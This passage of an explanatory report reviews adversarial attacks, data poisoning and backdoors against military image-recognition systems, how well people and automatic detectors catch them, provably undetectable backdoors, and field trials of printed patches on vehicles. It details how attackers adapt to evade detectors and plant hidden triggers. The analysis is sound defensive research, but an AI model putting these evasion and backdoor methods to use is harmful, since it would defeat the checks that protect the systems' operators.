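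In the experiments with the better attacks, AdvPP and ACA, participants gave lower ratings to the unaltered photographs too, and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. Apparently, seeing pictures that are hard to tell from real ones makes people doubt the real ones.

GPT-4o did the same task for up to $4.90 per attack, compared with about $293 for a human study. It accepted 95.8% of the unaltered pictures as real and caught about nine in ten of the altered ones from four of the attacks. But it caught only 29.5% from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to detect. As tested, it could therefore screen out crude alterations but would have missed most of those hardest to notice. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might do better.

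### Why distance says little about visibility

The limit ε applies equally to every pixel, but people notice some pixel changes more than others. If every value in a photograph of a clear sky rises by 8 brightness steps, the sky becomes slightly lighter and nobody notices. If neighbouring pixels instead go up and down by 8 in turn, the sky may look grainy, although ε and the overall length of the change are the same. A change can also be large by this measure and still go unnoticed, which Nguyen and Tran's warp exploits. For example, moving a picture of foliage sideways by one pixel changes nearly every value, many by a lot, but people see the same foliage.

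Changes to an image are harder to see against a busy background. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) shows this with a cartoon cat blended faintly into training pictures. The cat is hard to make out against a complex background but easy to see against plain white. A poisoner can therefore choose pictures with busy backgrounds, which in overhead imagery would mean favouring scrubland or a city over open desert.

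Dutta and Zhang build this into their measure of distance, which is the average over the patch of

s × |x − x′|, with s = 1/(σ + λ),

where x and x′ are the original and altered pixel values, σ measures the contrast around the pixel, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If σ is 0.01 on a smooth wall and 0.2 in a hedge, a change on the wall counts almost 20 times as much as an equal change in the hedge. Their program can therefore make large changes in the hedge at little cost.

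In a second test, M-Attack-V2's developers compared four attacks with the same limit, 16/255. Ten people saw ten altered pictures from each attack and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2. These figures rank the attacks but are not detection rates, because everyone had to choose 20. The average change per value was about 14 brightness steps for AnyAttack, 15 for SSA-CWA, 8 for M-Attack and 10 for M-Attack-V2. This explains some of the difference, but not why people chose AnyAttack's pictures so much more often than SSA-CWA's, which were altered slightly more.

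More elaborate measures are not obviously better. In the SCOOTER results, the automatic score ranks NCF first and AdvPP near the bottom, almost the reverse of the human ranking. Differences in sample size may explain part of this. Several of the measures compare whole sets of pictures, and at least one of them tends to give worse results for small sets. AdvPP produced only about 240 successful pictures, while NCF produced over 2,700. But measures that score pictures one at a time also did poorly. Even for TOPIQ, the best of 15, the correlation with human ratings was rarely above 0.3, and it was close to zero for three of the attacks.

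A defender therefore cannot infer from robust accuracy at 8/255 that people would notice larger changes or miss smaller ones. Dutta and Zhang's patch and Nguyen and Tran's warp both change pixels by far more than any usual ε.

### Guessing what the network saw

Someone who notices an odd pattern might still help if they could tell how the network would label it. Zhou and Firestone (2019) argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can do this surprisingly well. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people. Participants heard that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and in most experiments they had to guess those labels.

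Many of the pictures were "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as objects. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants still picked the network's label more often than chance would predict. In each of the experiments with altered digits, photographs with a small patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures, between 83% and 89% of participants did better than chance.

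Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and objected to how agreement was counted. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who matched the network twice counted as agreeing with it, just like a person who matched it 48 times. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network. On average, only about 10% of answers matched the network's, compared with 2% expected by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half of the pictures.

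Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. One of the fooling images contains a glowing orange curve, which the network labels a volcano. "Volcano" is easy to guess when the other choices are random. When the researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", and chose similarly plausible alternatives for nine more pictures, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, with chance at 25%. Agreement was at chance for static-like patterns that the researchers made themselves. Even on pictures chosen because ten networks nearly always gave the same answer, people agreed with a network only about 10% of the time.

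The two groups mostly disagree about how to interpret the numbers. Zhou and Firestone showed that agreement is above chance for many pictures, while Dujmović and colleagues showed that it is weak and depends on the alternatives offered. For an operator, the average is more useful. In the experiments closest to battlefield conditions, average agreement was 73.5% for corner patches and 59.6% for textured objects, compared with 50% by chance. Guessing would be easier with a military system that has a handful of classes than with one that has a thousand, but the classes would also resemble each other more, as the alternatives to "volcano" did.

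Even Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could guess a network's wrong label when the changes were tiny and spread across a whole photograph. They noted that some of these changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor, so the limit may lie in eyes and screens rather than in how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that other attacks change an object's colour or pose. In their view, networks often rely on features that people can see but ignore.

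### Whether the changes affect people too

If people merely ignore these features, the features might still influence them slightly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested for this. In the first experiment, 38 people saw each picture for a moment and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Changes of 32/255 towards the wrong label raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points, compared with the same changes turned upside down. Changes that large may simply have covered up useful detail.

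A later experiment provides stronger evidence. In it, 389 people had unlimited time to compare two versions of one photograph, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were asked to pick the more cat-like version in some rounds and the more truck-like version in others. Because the pictures stayed the same, participants could not do well just by choosing the more distorted one. With changes of 2/255, they gave the answer the network predicted 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The effect grew with the size of the change.

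A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the changes gave the predicted answer 85.3% of the time at the same limit. People also made few mistakes when asked to name what a single altered picture showed, even at 16/255. The effect on people is real but very small, and it appeared only when the picture's obvious content gave no help with the question. It gives no reason to expect an analyst to mistake a clearly visible tank for a truck. The changes might mislead an analyst about a blurred vehicle at the edge of a frame, but these experiments did not test that.

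Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks both pick up subtle regularities in natural pictures. This fits the proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations carry real information about the class, and adds that people respond to a little of it.

### From the experiment to the analyst's desk

In nearly all of these tests, people knew that some pictures had been altered, and their only task was to find them. Between a fifth and four fifths of the pictures were altered. An analyst has other work and may go months without encountering an altered frame.

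When altered frames are rare, most alarms can be false even if the analyst is good at spotting alterations. Suppose ten frames in 10,000 are altered, and an analyst performs as well as the participants who looked at M-Attack-V2 pictures at 16/255, flagging 42% of the altered frames and 2% of the others. The analyst would catch about four altered frames and raise about 200 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 50 would be genuine. Few organisations would keep investigating at that rate. The analyst would probably catch fewer than 42%, because they would not have been warned to look for alterations.

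One small test came closer to these conditions, though it used text instead of pictures. In *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), six doctoral students in machine learning searched 100 short film-review sentences for poisoned ones. They had read the paper about the attack and had unlimited time, but nobody told them whether any sentence was poisoned. One was, and two of the six students found it. *SteganoBackdoor* draws no conclusions from so few people and notes that even one poisoned sentence in 100 is an artificially high share.

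The experiments also used pictures of birds, faces, cars and traffic signs, which everyone knows how to read, rather than the thermal or radar images an analyst sees. On the other hand, analysts have two advantages that the experiments didn't test. They know what a particular sensor's normal faults look like, and they can compare a suspicious video frame with the ones before and after it.

An analyst looking at a live frame can spot a tank without noticing that the image has been tampered with. The tank remains perfectly visible in most of these attacks, so they are dangerous mainly when the network's output determines which frames a person sees. Recognizing the object doesn't protect reviewers of training data, because a clean-label poisoned image matches its label, and they can judge it correctly and still approve it.

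## Why automatic checks miss tampered data

Software can examine every frame and training picture, and can measure things people cannot see, such as the numbers inside a network's layers. It can look for odd statistics in an input, outliers in a training set, or signs of a trigger in a finished model. A ground station can check the incoming frames and the model. A force that trains its own network can also check the training set, while one that buys a network may have only the weights.

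Each kind of check relies on an assumption about how tampered data differ from clean data. Some checks work very well when that assumption holds, but they tend to fail when an attacker knows the assumption or when an attack happens not to fit it.

### Odd inputs

An input detector runs beside the classifier and accepts or rejects each image. The simplest kind rejects images that the classifier labels with low confidence. This works poorly against tampering because attacked images often get high confidence, as Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014. Another kind measures how far the classifier's internal numbers for an image are from those for the training images. In the truck-and-tank example, it would easily catch the point (40, 0), which is 38.5 units from the centre of the tank cloud.

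Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested confidence and distance checks on an unusual attack. The attack altered images so heavily that people would struggle to recognise them, yet the network kept its original, correct label with almost full confidence. Borji set each check to reject 5% of clean images. The confidence check and a related check that combines all the class scores flagged none of the altered images, while the distance check flagged every one. But when Borji adapted the attack to the distance check, the images got past it and the attack worked as well as before.

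Research on small changes had reached a similar result nine years earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors that other researchers had proposed over the previous year. Some used a second neural network to tell attacked images from normal ones. Others ran statistical tests, blurred the input or randomised it.

Two of the detectors were trained on examples of attacked images. On handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of attacks that weren't designed to evade them. On CIFAR-10 photographs, catching 70% of attacks also meant rejecting 40% of normal images. An attacker who knew about the detectors could evade them every time, even on digits, with changes only about 10% larger. Of the ten detectors, five gave no extra protection against such an attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

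The detectors had learned to recognise adversarial examples made by particular attack methods. Carlini and Wagner concluded that not all adversarial examples have the traits people had thought they shared. A detector built from a neural network also has much the same weakness as the classifier it protects, so an attacker who can fool the classifier can often fool the detector too.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

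Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting attacked images is closely linked to classifying them correctly. Given unlimited computing time, someone could turn a detector that is robust to changes of size ε into a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier than classification.

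"Robust" has an exact meaning here. The detector must label the unaltered picture x correctly, and for every altered version within ε it must either give the correct label or reject the picture. Suppose a detector manages this for ε = 8/255, and an attacker has changed x by up to 4/255 to make a new picture, x̂. The classifier sees only x̂ and works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label, which must be correct.
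2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all pictures within 4/255 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that picture.

The search always finds a picture, because x itself is within 4/255 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any picture it finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from x, so the detector's label for it is also correct. The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

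The search is impractical because even a small picture has too many altered versions to try, so the theorem does not yield a usable classifier. It also does not prove that robust detectors are impossible.

It does provide a way to test whether a claim is believable. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% for changes with an overall length of 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a length of 1.45, but the best known classifier had only 30%. Most developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, so the most likely explanation is that a better attack would have lowered the figures. The alternative is that unlimited computing time makes robust classification much easier. Tramèr could not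 rule this out, but thought it unlikely because robust classification seems to be limited by a shortage of training data.

A detector can still be useful, since the theorem allows it to handle changes up to twice as large as a classifier can. Tramèr compared two defences with mathematically guaranteed results on CIFAR-10. One classified 39% of images correctly under any change up to 4/255, and the other, which could also reject images, was robust on 37% at 8/255. The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, such as a printed panel on a tank, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not add up across images as the proof requires.

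### Outliers in a training set

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, described a way to find poisoned pictures in a training set. The developer trains a network on the suspect set. For each label, the developer records the numbers that its pictures produce in one of the network's later layers, subtracts their average, and finds the direction in which they vary most. Each picture's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The developer removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

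In the truck-and-tank example, suppose the points labelled "truck" are 95 real trucks at (−1.5, 0) and five tanks at (1.5, 0) that an attacker has mislabelled. Their average is at −1.35 on the horizontal axis. Each real truck scores 0.15², or about 0.02, and each tank scores 2.85², or about 8.1, so the tanks are easy to spot.

Real photographs vary too much for automatic checks to find poisoned pictures from raw pixels. Tran and colleagues found that the poisoned pictures stood out only in the layers of a trained network. A trigger predicts the false label so well that training amplifies the network's response to it, which makes the poisoned pictures detectable.

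The method assumes that the poisoned pictures form a separate group. If π is the poisoned share of a class and σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction, then Tran and colleagues can guarantee separation when

(distance between the averages of the two groups)² ≥ 6σ²/π.

The averages have to be about 11σ apart at a poisoned share of 5%, and about 77σ apart at 0.1%. This condition is stricter than necessary, and the method often works without it, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find in a large class. Souly and colleagues found that, at least for language models, the number of poisoned items an attacker needs hardly grows with the collection, so a smaller poisoned share can be enough in a larger collection.

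The method works well against simple backdoors. Tran and colleagues added a small visible trigger to 250 CIFAR-10 pictures and gave them a false label, which put them in a class with 5,000 clean pictures. A network trained on this set misclassified about 90% of test images that had the trigger. In their experiments, the method removed most, and often all, of the poisoned pictures. After retraining, the network's error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

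*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test with 100 poisoned pictures among 800, all with labels that a person would accept. The automatic check was told which class to search and was allowed to flag 135 pictures. It found none of the poisoned pictures for most pairs of classes tested, and almost half of them at best. The network represented the poisoned pictures much like the clean ones, so there was no gap between groups for the check to find.

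### Signs of a trigger in a finished model

A buyer without the training set can still search the model for a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) introduced a way to do this called trigger reconstruction. For each class, a program searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign that class to almost any picture. Making a clean model label every vehicle a "truck" should take a large change to the pictures. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model probably has a backdoor, and the pattern is an estimate of its trigger.

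In the three-input version of the truck-and-tank unit, a tank at (1.5, 0) scores 3. In the clean unit, x₁ has to change by more than 1.5 to turn the answer into "truck". In the backdoored unit, the yellow-square input x₃ has a weight of −6, so a change of just over 0.5 in x₃ is enough.

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In each round, research teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on a hidden set of clean and backdoored models. The main score was the AUC, which usually runs from 0.5, for a detector that cannot tell clean models from backdoored ones, to 1.0, for perfect separation (*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, 2024).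 The table shows the scores for trigger reconstruction, with the range across teams and rounds.

| Type of model | Rounds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Text tasks with smaller language models | 5 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning in a simulated world | 2 | 1.00 |
| Android app files | 1 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
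| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The object-detection scores are the most encouraging for military users. Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours to check one detector, because they had to try so many combinations of boxes and classes. ODSCAN, a program from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, takes a few hundred seconds. On 594 object detectors, about half of them backdoored, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for older methods. It succeeds partly because backdoors in object detectors mostly use patches, which an attacker can stick on a real object, and trigger reconstruction works best on patches.

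Reconstructing a trigger can also give a person something to examine. In a related contest, 100 people tried to identify the triggers that a TrojAI group had recovered, choosing from eight options. They recognised a clownfish patch 92% of the time. When the trigger changed the whole picture's texture to elephant skin, they were right 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Reese and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction assumes a trigger is small and always the same. They also report that many detectors had adapted to the kind of model used in a particular round and did less well on others. A buyer with a single unfamiliar model has no such round to practise on. The other main approach, which looks for unusual statistics in the weights, was faster but became less reliable as models grew.

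High scores also depended on strong backdoors. Four detectors had perfect scores on large language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors mattered much less, with a median drop in AUC of under 0.05. An attacker with many chances might accept a trigger that works only some of the time.

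The detectors also raised false alarms on clean models. Some of these models had learned shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, that the detectors flagged as planted triggers. A force might still be right to reject such a model, even though no one had sabotaged it, because an opponent could exploit the shortcut too.

### Triggers that change after training

In July 2026, Feng and colleagues tested several detectors against their attack, Lilith. The training set contains one faint trigger, and the attacker later uses others that the network has never seen. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the new triggers worked on 97.1% of test images, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.1 percentage points.

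Three detectors that inspect inputs while the model is running (IBD-PSC, SCALE-UP and Beatrix) performed near chance and caught few of the triggered images. A fourth, STRIP, overlays other pictures on the input and measures how much the model's answers vary. It relies on a trigger keeping the answer the same whatever is overlaid, but its scores for clean and triggered images overlapped heavily. The spectral check on the training set did not clearly separate the poisoned pictures from the clean ones either.

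Lilith's triggers look different but produce similar numbers inside the network, so a check for one repeated pattern has little to detect. Methods that changed the network's internal features suppressed the attack better, but often reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs more. The detection results come from the attack's developers, who used a default setting with small photographs, and do not include trigger reconstruction. The results are strong evidence against relying on the five checks tested, but weaker evidence about detection in general.

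Language models have a comparable problem. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors might close some of these gaps. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient detector can detect a backdoor planted in certain networks. An efficient detector is one whose running time stays manageable as the network grows.

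The attacker is a dishonest supplier who trains the model. One construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, the technique that NSA recommends for protecting data files. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the supplier's secret key. A buyer who can only try inputs and observe the answers could test the model for years without finding a wrong answer caused by the backdoor. Someone who read the model's code might notice the signature check, however, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

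The stronger result holds even if the buyer has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer learns from data. The supplier trains the network on the buyer's data using the agreed method and tampers only with the random numbers. These look like ordinary random draws but contain a secret pattern that lets the supplier change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

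A test that could tell these numbers from untampered ones would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Anyone who could do that efficiently could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these lattice problems are hard, though nobody has proved it, and use them as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for a network with a more common type of unit, which relies on a different unproved assumption.

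The result limits how well a buyer can test for robustness. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers. If a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in one, a buyer cannot distinguish a robust classifier from one in which every input has an adversarial example.

The proof does not cover deep networks in which developers train all the layers, the kind that armed forces would normally buy. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The secret pattern is also the same for every input, so an observer could work it out by comparing one altered input with its original.

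The proof concerns a supplier who controls the training process, and an outsider who slips pictures into a collection has far less power. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, and cite spectral signatures as a reason. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit for backdoors that depend on false labels. If training can teach a model the attacker's hidden rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

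Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together. When it was hard, both stayed at chance. The limit is only partly reassuring because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor, and there may be none before the first attack. The proof also doesn't cover detecting whether a model has a secret rule, or poisoned pictures that the attacker has optimised.

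### When tampering is rare

When tampering is rare, false alarms outnumber real detections, whether software or analysts do the checking. Suppose 100 images in a million are tampered with, and a detector catches 95% of them while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 95 images and wrongly flags 9,999, so only about one alarm in 106 is real.

At 30 seconds per image, a person would need 84 hours to check the alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. Borji's detectors were set to a false-alarm rate of 5%. TrojAI's figures for object detectors come from a test in which about half the models were backdoored, so a force that buys mostly models without backdoors would also see worse results.

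A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged images, would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones if the two checks made their mistakes independently. Two programs that look for the same kind of oddity probably would not, which is one reason to compare different sensors instead. A general-purpose model may also be a poor second check if, like GPT-4o, it misses most of the subtlest changes.

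False alarms do less harm in a training set than in a live feed, because a developer can discard every flagged picture without reviewing it. In this example, that removes 95 of the 100 tampered pictures and loses about 1% of the collection. The remaining five could still matter, since Shafahi and colleagues needed only one tampered picture when they retrained just the last layer of a network. The discarded 1% may not be a random sample. An untampered picture of a rare missile launcher is also an outlier, so this check could remove many of the examples a military collection most needs.

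## What happens when attacks meet real military sensors

Most of the attacks described so far changed an image file, which an opponent can reach only by breaking into the system that holds it. An opponent who can change only the scene has a harder task. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues at the RAND Corporation examined how well such attacks would work against cameras, radar and voice recognition. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects threaten US military AI less than academic research implies. Sceptics of the threat still rely mainly on this report. Its strongest evidence is the camera trial, which used a real vehicle and a real drone, though a field test in 2026 has narrowed the conclusions that the trial supports.

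### What a printed pattern loses

Distance removes fine detail. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) studied decals for the flat upper surfaces of vehicles. They calculate how many cells of the printed design, measured along one side, fall within a single image pixel:

ρ = R × g / s,

where R is the number of cells along one side of the decal, s is the length of that side, and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a 2-metre decal with 256 cells per side and pixels that cover 5.6 cm, ρ is about 7. Each pixel therefore records the average colour of a block of roughly 7 × 7 cells, and the whole decal takes up about 36 × 36 pixels. From twice the height, with the same lens, it would take up 18 × 18.

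In a simulation, the decal became much less effective as the camera rose. With the camera almost directly overhead at 19 to 30 metres, the decal made a network miss 69% of the vehicles it had previously outlined. That fell to 18% at 30 to 40 metres and 4% at 50 to 63 metres. The decal also worked less well from the side, where a flat surface looks narrower. Across all heights, its success rate fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light made less difference, with 17% success in the morning and 11% in the evening. The attacker had this network's weights, and the test covered only three vehicles.

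Printing was less of an obstacle than researchers usually assume. A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, so Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and limited their attack decal to the scanned colours. Compared with a decal limited to a generic set of colours, this one was less effective against some networks but more effective against three of the six ordinary networks that label images pixel by pixel. They tested two likely explanations, that the printer's colours were duller or that there were fewer of them, and neither held up.

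The attack loses more of its effect when one pattern has to work for every view. When the researchers fitted a decal to a single frame, with no limits on colour or detail, it removed 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered. A decal that had to work on every vehicle, from every height, removed 6.5%. With the printing limits, the two decals removed 26% and 3%. An attacker in the field needs the general-purpose decal, whose effect is mostly limited to the area it covers.

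Sensor noise probably matters less than blur. Random changes did little in the linear example, so moderate noise should not undo a pattern that has survived the lens's blur. Real networks are not fully linear, though, and noise did defeat one of RAND's attacks on speech.

### A Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues based their study on an imagined conflict in which one side, Blue, is looking for a valuable object that its opponent, Red, wants to hide. Blue has camera images, synthetic aperture radar (SAR) and intercepted signals, but its people can examine only a small share of them. AI systems therefore search everything, and people review only the positive detections, so nobody checks for objects the software missed.

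Red cannot edit Blue's files in this scenario, so it has to use paint, stickers, reflectors or altered transmissions. The researchers excluded file editing because they reasoned that an intruder already inside Blue's network could launch more destructive attacks.

For the camera trial, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert. A professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team put printed patches on the Jeep in some runs and on the ground along its route in others. They then ran the footage through three object detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images. The team designed the patches with full knowledge of these detectors to give Red the best chance.

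When the researchers pasted the patches into image files, detection rates fell almost to zero. The printed patches were much less effective. At 100 feet (30 metres), they could still make a detector report one Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, they stopped working because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

The trial had some limitations. None of the three detectors had a class for Jeeps, two were trained on scenes of towns and suburbs instead of desert, and one often labeled the Jeep a building. Without patches, all three still located the Jeep in most frames, so the patches had detections to disrupt. But Zhang and colleagues give no detection rates for the real footage, which makes it hard to say how quickly the effect faded.

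They also extrapolated from the drone to an aircraft at 25,000 feet, watching from as far away as 250 km, and concluded that Red would plausibly need patches at least the size of a football field, which would rule out use on moving vehicles. This is the least secure part of the argument, because the patch size needed depends on how much ground each pixel covers, and a longer lens can make up for distance. A camera that shows a truck in enough detail to identify it will also show much of the pattern on its roof. The extrapolation works better for a detector that can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels, since those pixels can show almost none of a small pattern.

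### Seen once every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues add that even a patch that worked 99% of the time would not hide a moving vehicle from video. At 30 frames per second, the detector would find the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds. They consider this enough for good software to follow the vehicle. They state in an endnote that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely.

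If that were true, the vehicle would have about a 5% chance of staying hidden for ten seconds (0.99 to the power of 300) and about a one in 70 million chance of staying hidden for a minute.

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, however, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, trained a detector on military video using only every fifteenth frame, because the frames in between added nothing new. If the patch either works or fails for five seconds at a time, the detector still finds the vehicle in 1% of frames, but the average interval between sightings rises to 500 seconds, more than eight minutes. In the extreme case, the patch works throughout 99 flights out of 100 and fails throughout the other.

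The desert trial suggests that errors come in runs, because the patches worked at some heights and failed at others, and a drone's height changes little between frames. This can also help the defender, since an aircraft that climbs or circles will probably reach a position where the patch fails and then detect the vehicle in many consecutive frames. That is better evidence than isolated detections, which could be false alarms. The figure of 3.3 seconds is therefore unsound, but a patch still seems unlikely to defeat long observation from a moving aircraft. This argument is much weaker for a fixed camera or a satellite that takes one picture.

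### Printed patches above 100 feet

Two years before RAND, researchers at TNO reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) describes patches that cover a small part of a large military asset and prevent software from detecting the asset, and calls them a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. According to Shrestha and colleagues, however, the TNO team also found that the patches became less effective when seen from further away.

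*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) provides the best evidence that the effect can reach beyond 100 feet. Woo and Lee printed patches on coated paper and tested them on real cars. At one site they filmed from about the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and at the other from a drone at 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, an older but widely used model.

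At the lower site, a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its usual level. At 60 metres, the three results were 21%, 51% and 75%. Across both sets of results, a car that would normally score 0.92 would score between 0.18 and 0.69. Whether the detector would miss the car depends on the threshold its operators set, and Woo and Lee do not report how many cars it missed.

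Some of the drop may also have had nothing to do with the pattern. The digital test used *mean average precision* (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 100 that combines finding objects with labelling them correctly. The optimised roof patch cut mAP from 56 to 6, but a random roof patch cut it to 20. In the field, the researchers compared patched cars only with bare ones, so a plain sheet of paper might have produced part of the effect.

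The digital test was also a poor guide to which patch would work best outdoors. In image files, strips around the car reduced confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. Outdoors, the strips were clearly weaker, reducing confidence by 57% in one test and 25% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in position and changes in viewpoint disturb strips on the ground, while a roof patch moves with the car.

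Shrestha and colleagues also ran a physical test, using two die-cast model vehicles photographed from heights scaled up to match their simulation. They took 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range, each showing a vehicle with and without the printed decal, and the decal never made the detector lose the vehicle. With so few photographs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%. Even in simulation, the decals made detectors lose only 3 to 7% of vehicles, so the physical result is not very surprising. At a true rate of 5%, all 21 attempts would fail about a third of the time. In the simulation, a decal of the same size without the attack pattern produced between half and nine-tenths of the effect on detectors, which supports the suspicion about Woo and Lee's paper sheets.

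Tests described as "real-world" are often much smaller than the phrase suggests. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports such a test on 1:24 scale models of an Audi. Scale models reproduce a car's angles and proportions but not dirt, haze, vibration or the movement of an aircraft. *VFACamou* (2026), a paper on clothing meant to hide people from drones, similarly notes that most studies use flat images and neglect real conditions. It adds that people easily spot the usual patterns, which is a serious drawback for soldiers who must hide from human observers as well as software.

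These trials support a weaker version of RAND's conclusion. Physical patches become much less effective as height and viewing angle increase, but 100 feet is not a general limit. None of the trials shows a printed pattern reliably hiding a full-sized vehicle from an aircraft at military distances.

### Infrared cameras and ships

A faint digital pattern avoids these losses if the attacker can add it after the camera has formed the image. Van Lier and colleagues tested this on ordinary and mid-wave infrared video of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a pickup truck. They trained a single pattern that changed no pixel value by more than 8/255 and laid it over every frame.

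A pattern trained only on infrared daytime video from 1,500 metres reduced the detector's average mAP from 55 to 7 across seven other distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, and a shuffled copy of the pattern reduced the score only to 46. The detector performed poorly at long range even without an attack, scoring 10 at 4,500 metres compared with 86 at 1,000 metres.

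Patterns trained on two vehicles also worked on the other seven, but only with the camera and at the time of day the researchers had built them for. The table shows the average reduction in mAP, in per cent.

| Pattern built for | Used on visible, day | Used on infrared, day | Used on infrared, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, day | 75 | 7 | 2 |
| Infrared, day | 29 | 97 | 39 |
| Infrared, night | 18 | 42 | 87 |

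An attacker would therefore need to know which camera was in use. But the researchers trained a separate detector for each kind of video, so the change of detector may explain the weaker results as much as the change of camera does.

Van Lier and colleagues relied on their own judgment that the pattern was hard to see, and they acknowledge that a trained operator might notice it. A detector that suddenly stops reporting anything would also look suspicious. They consider such an attack unlikely against a well-protected military system, because the attacker needs a copy of the model to design the pattern and access to the camera or its data to use it. They mention maintenance visits, software updates and suppliers as possible routes.

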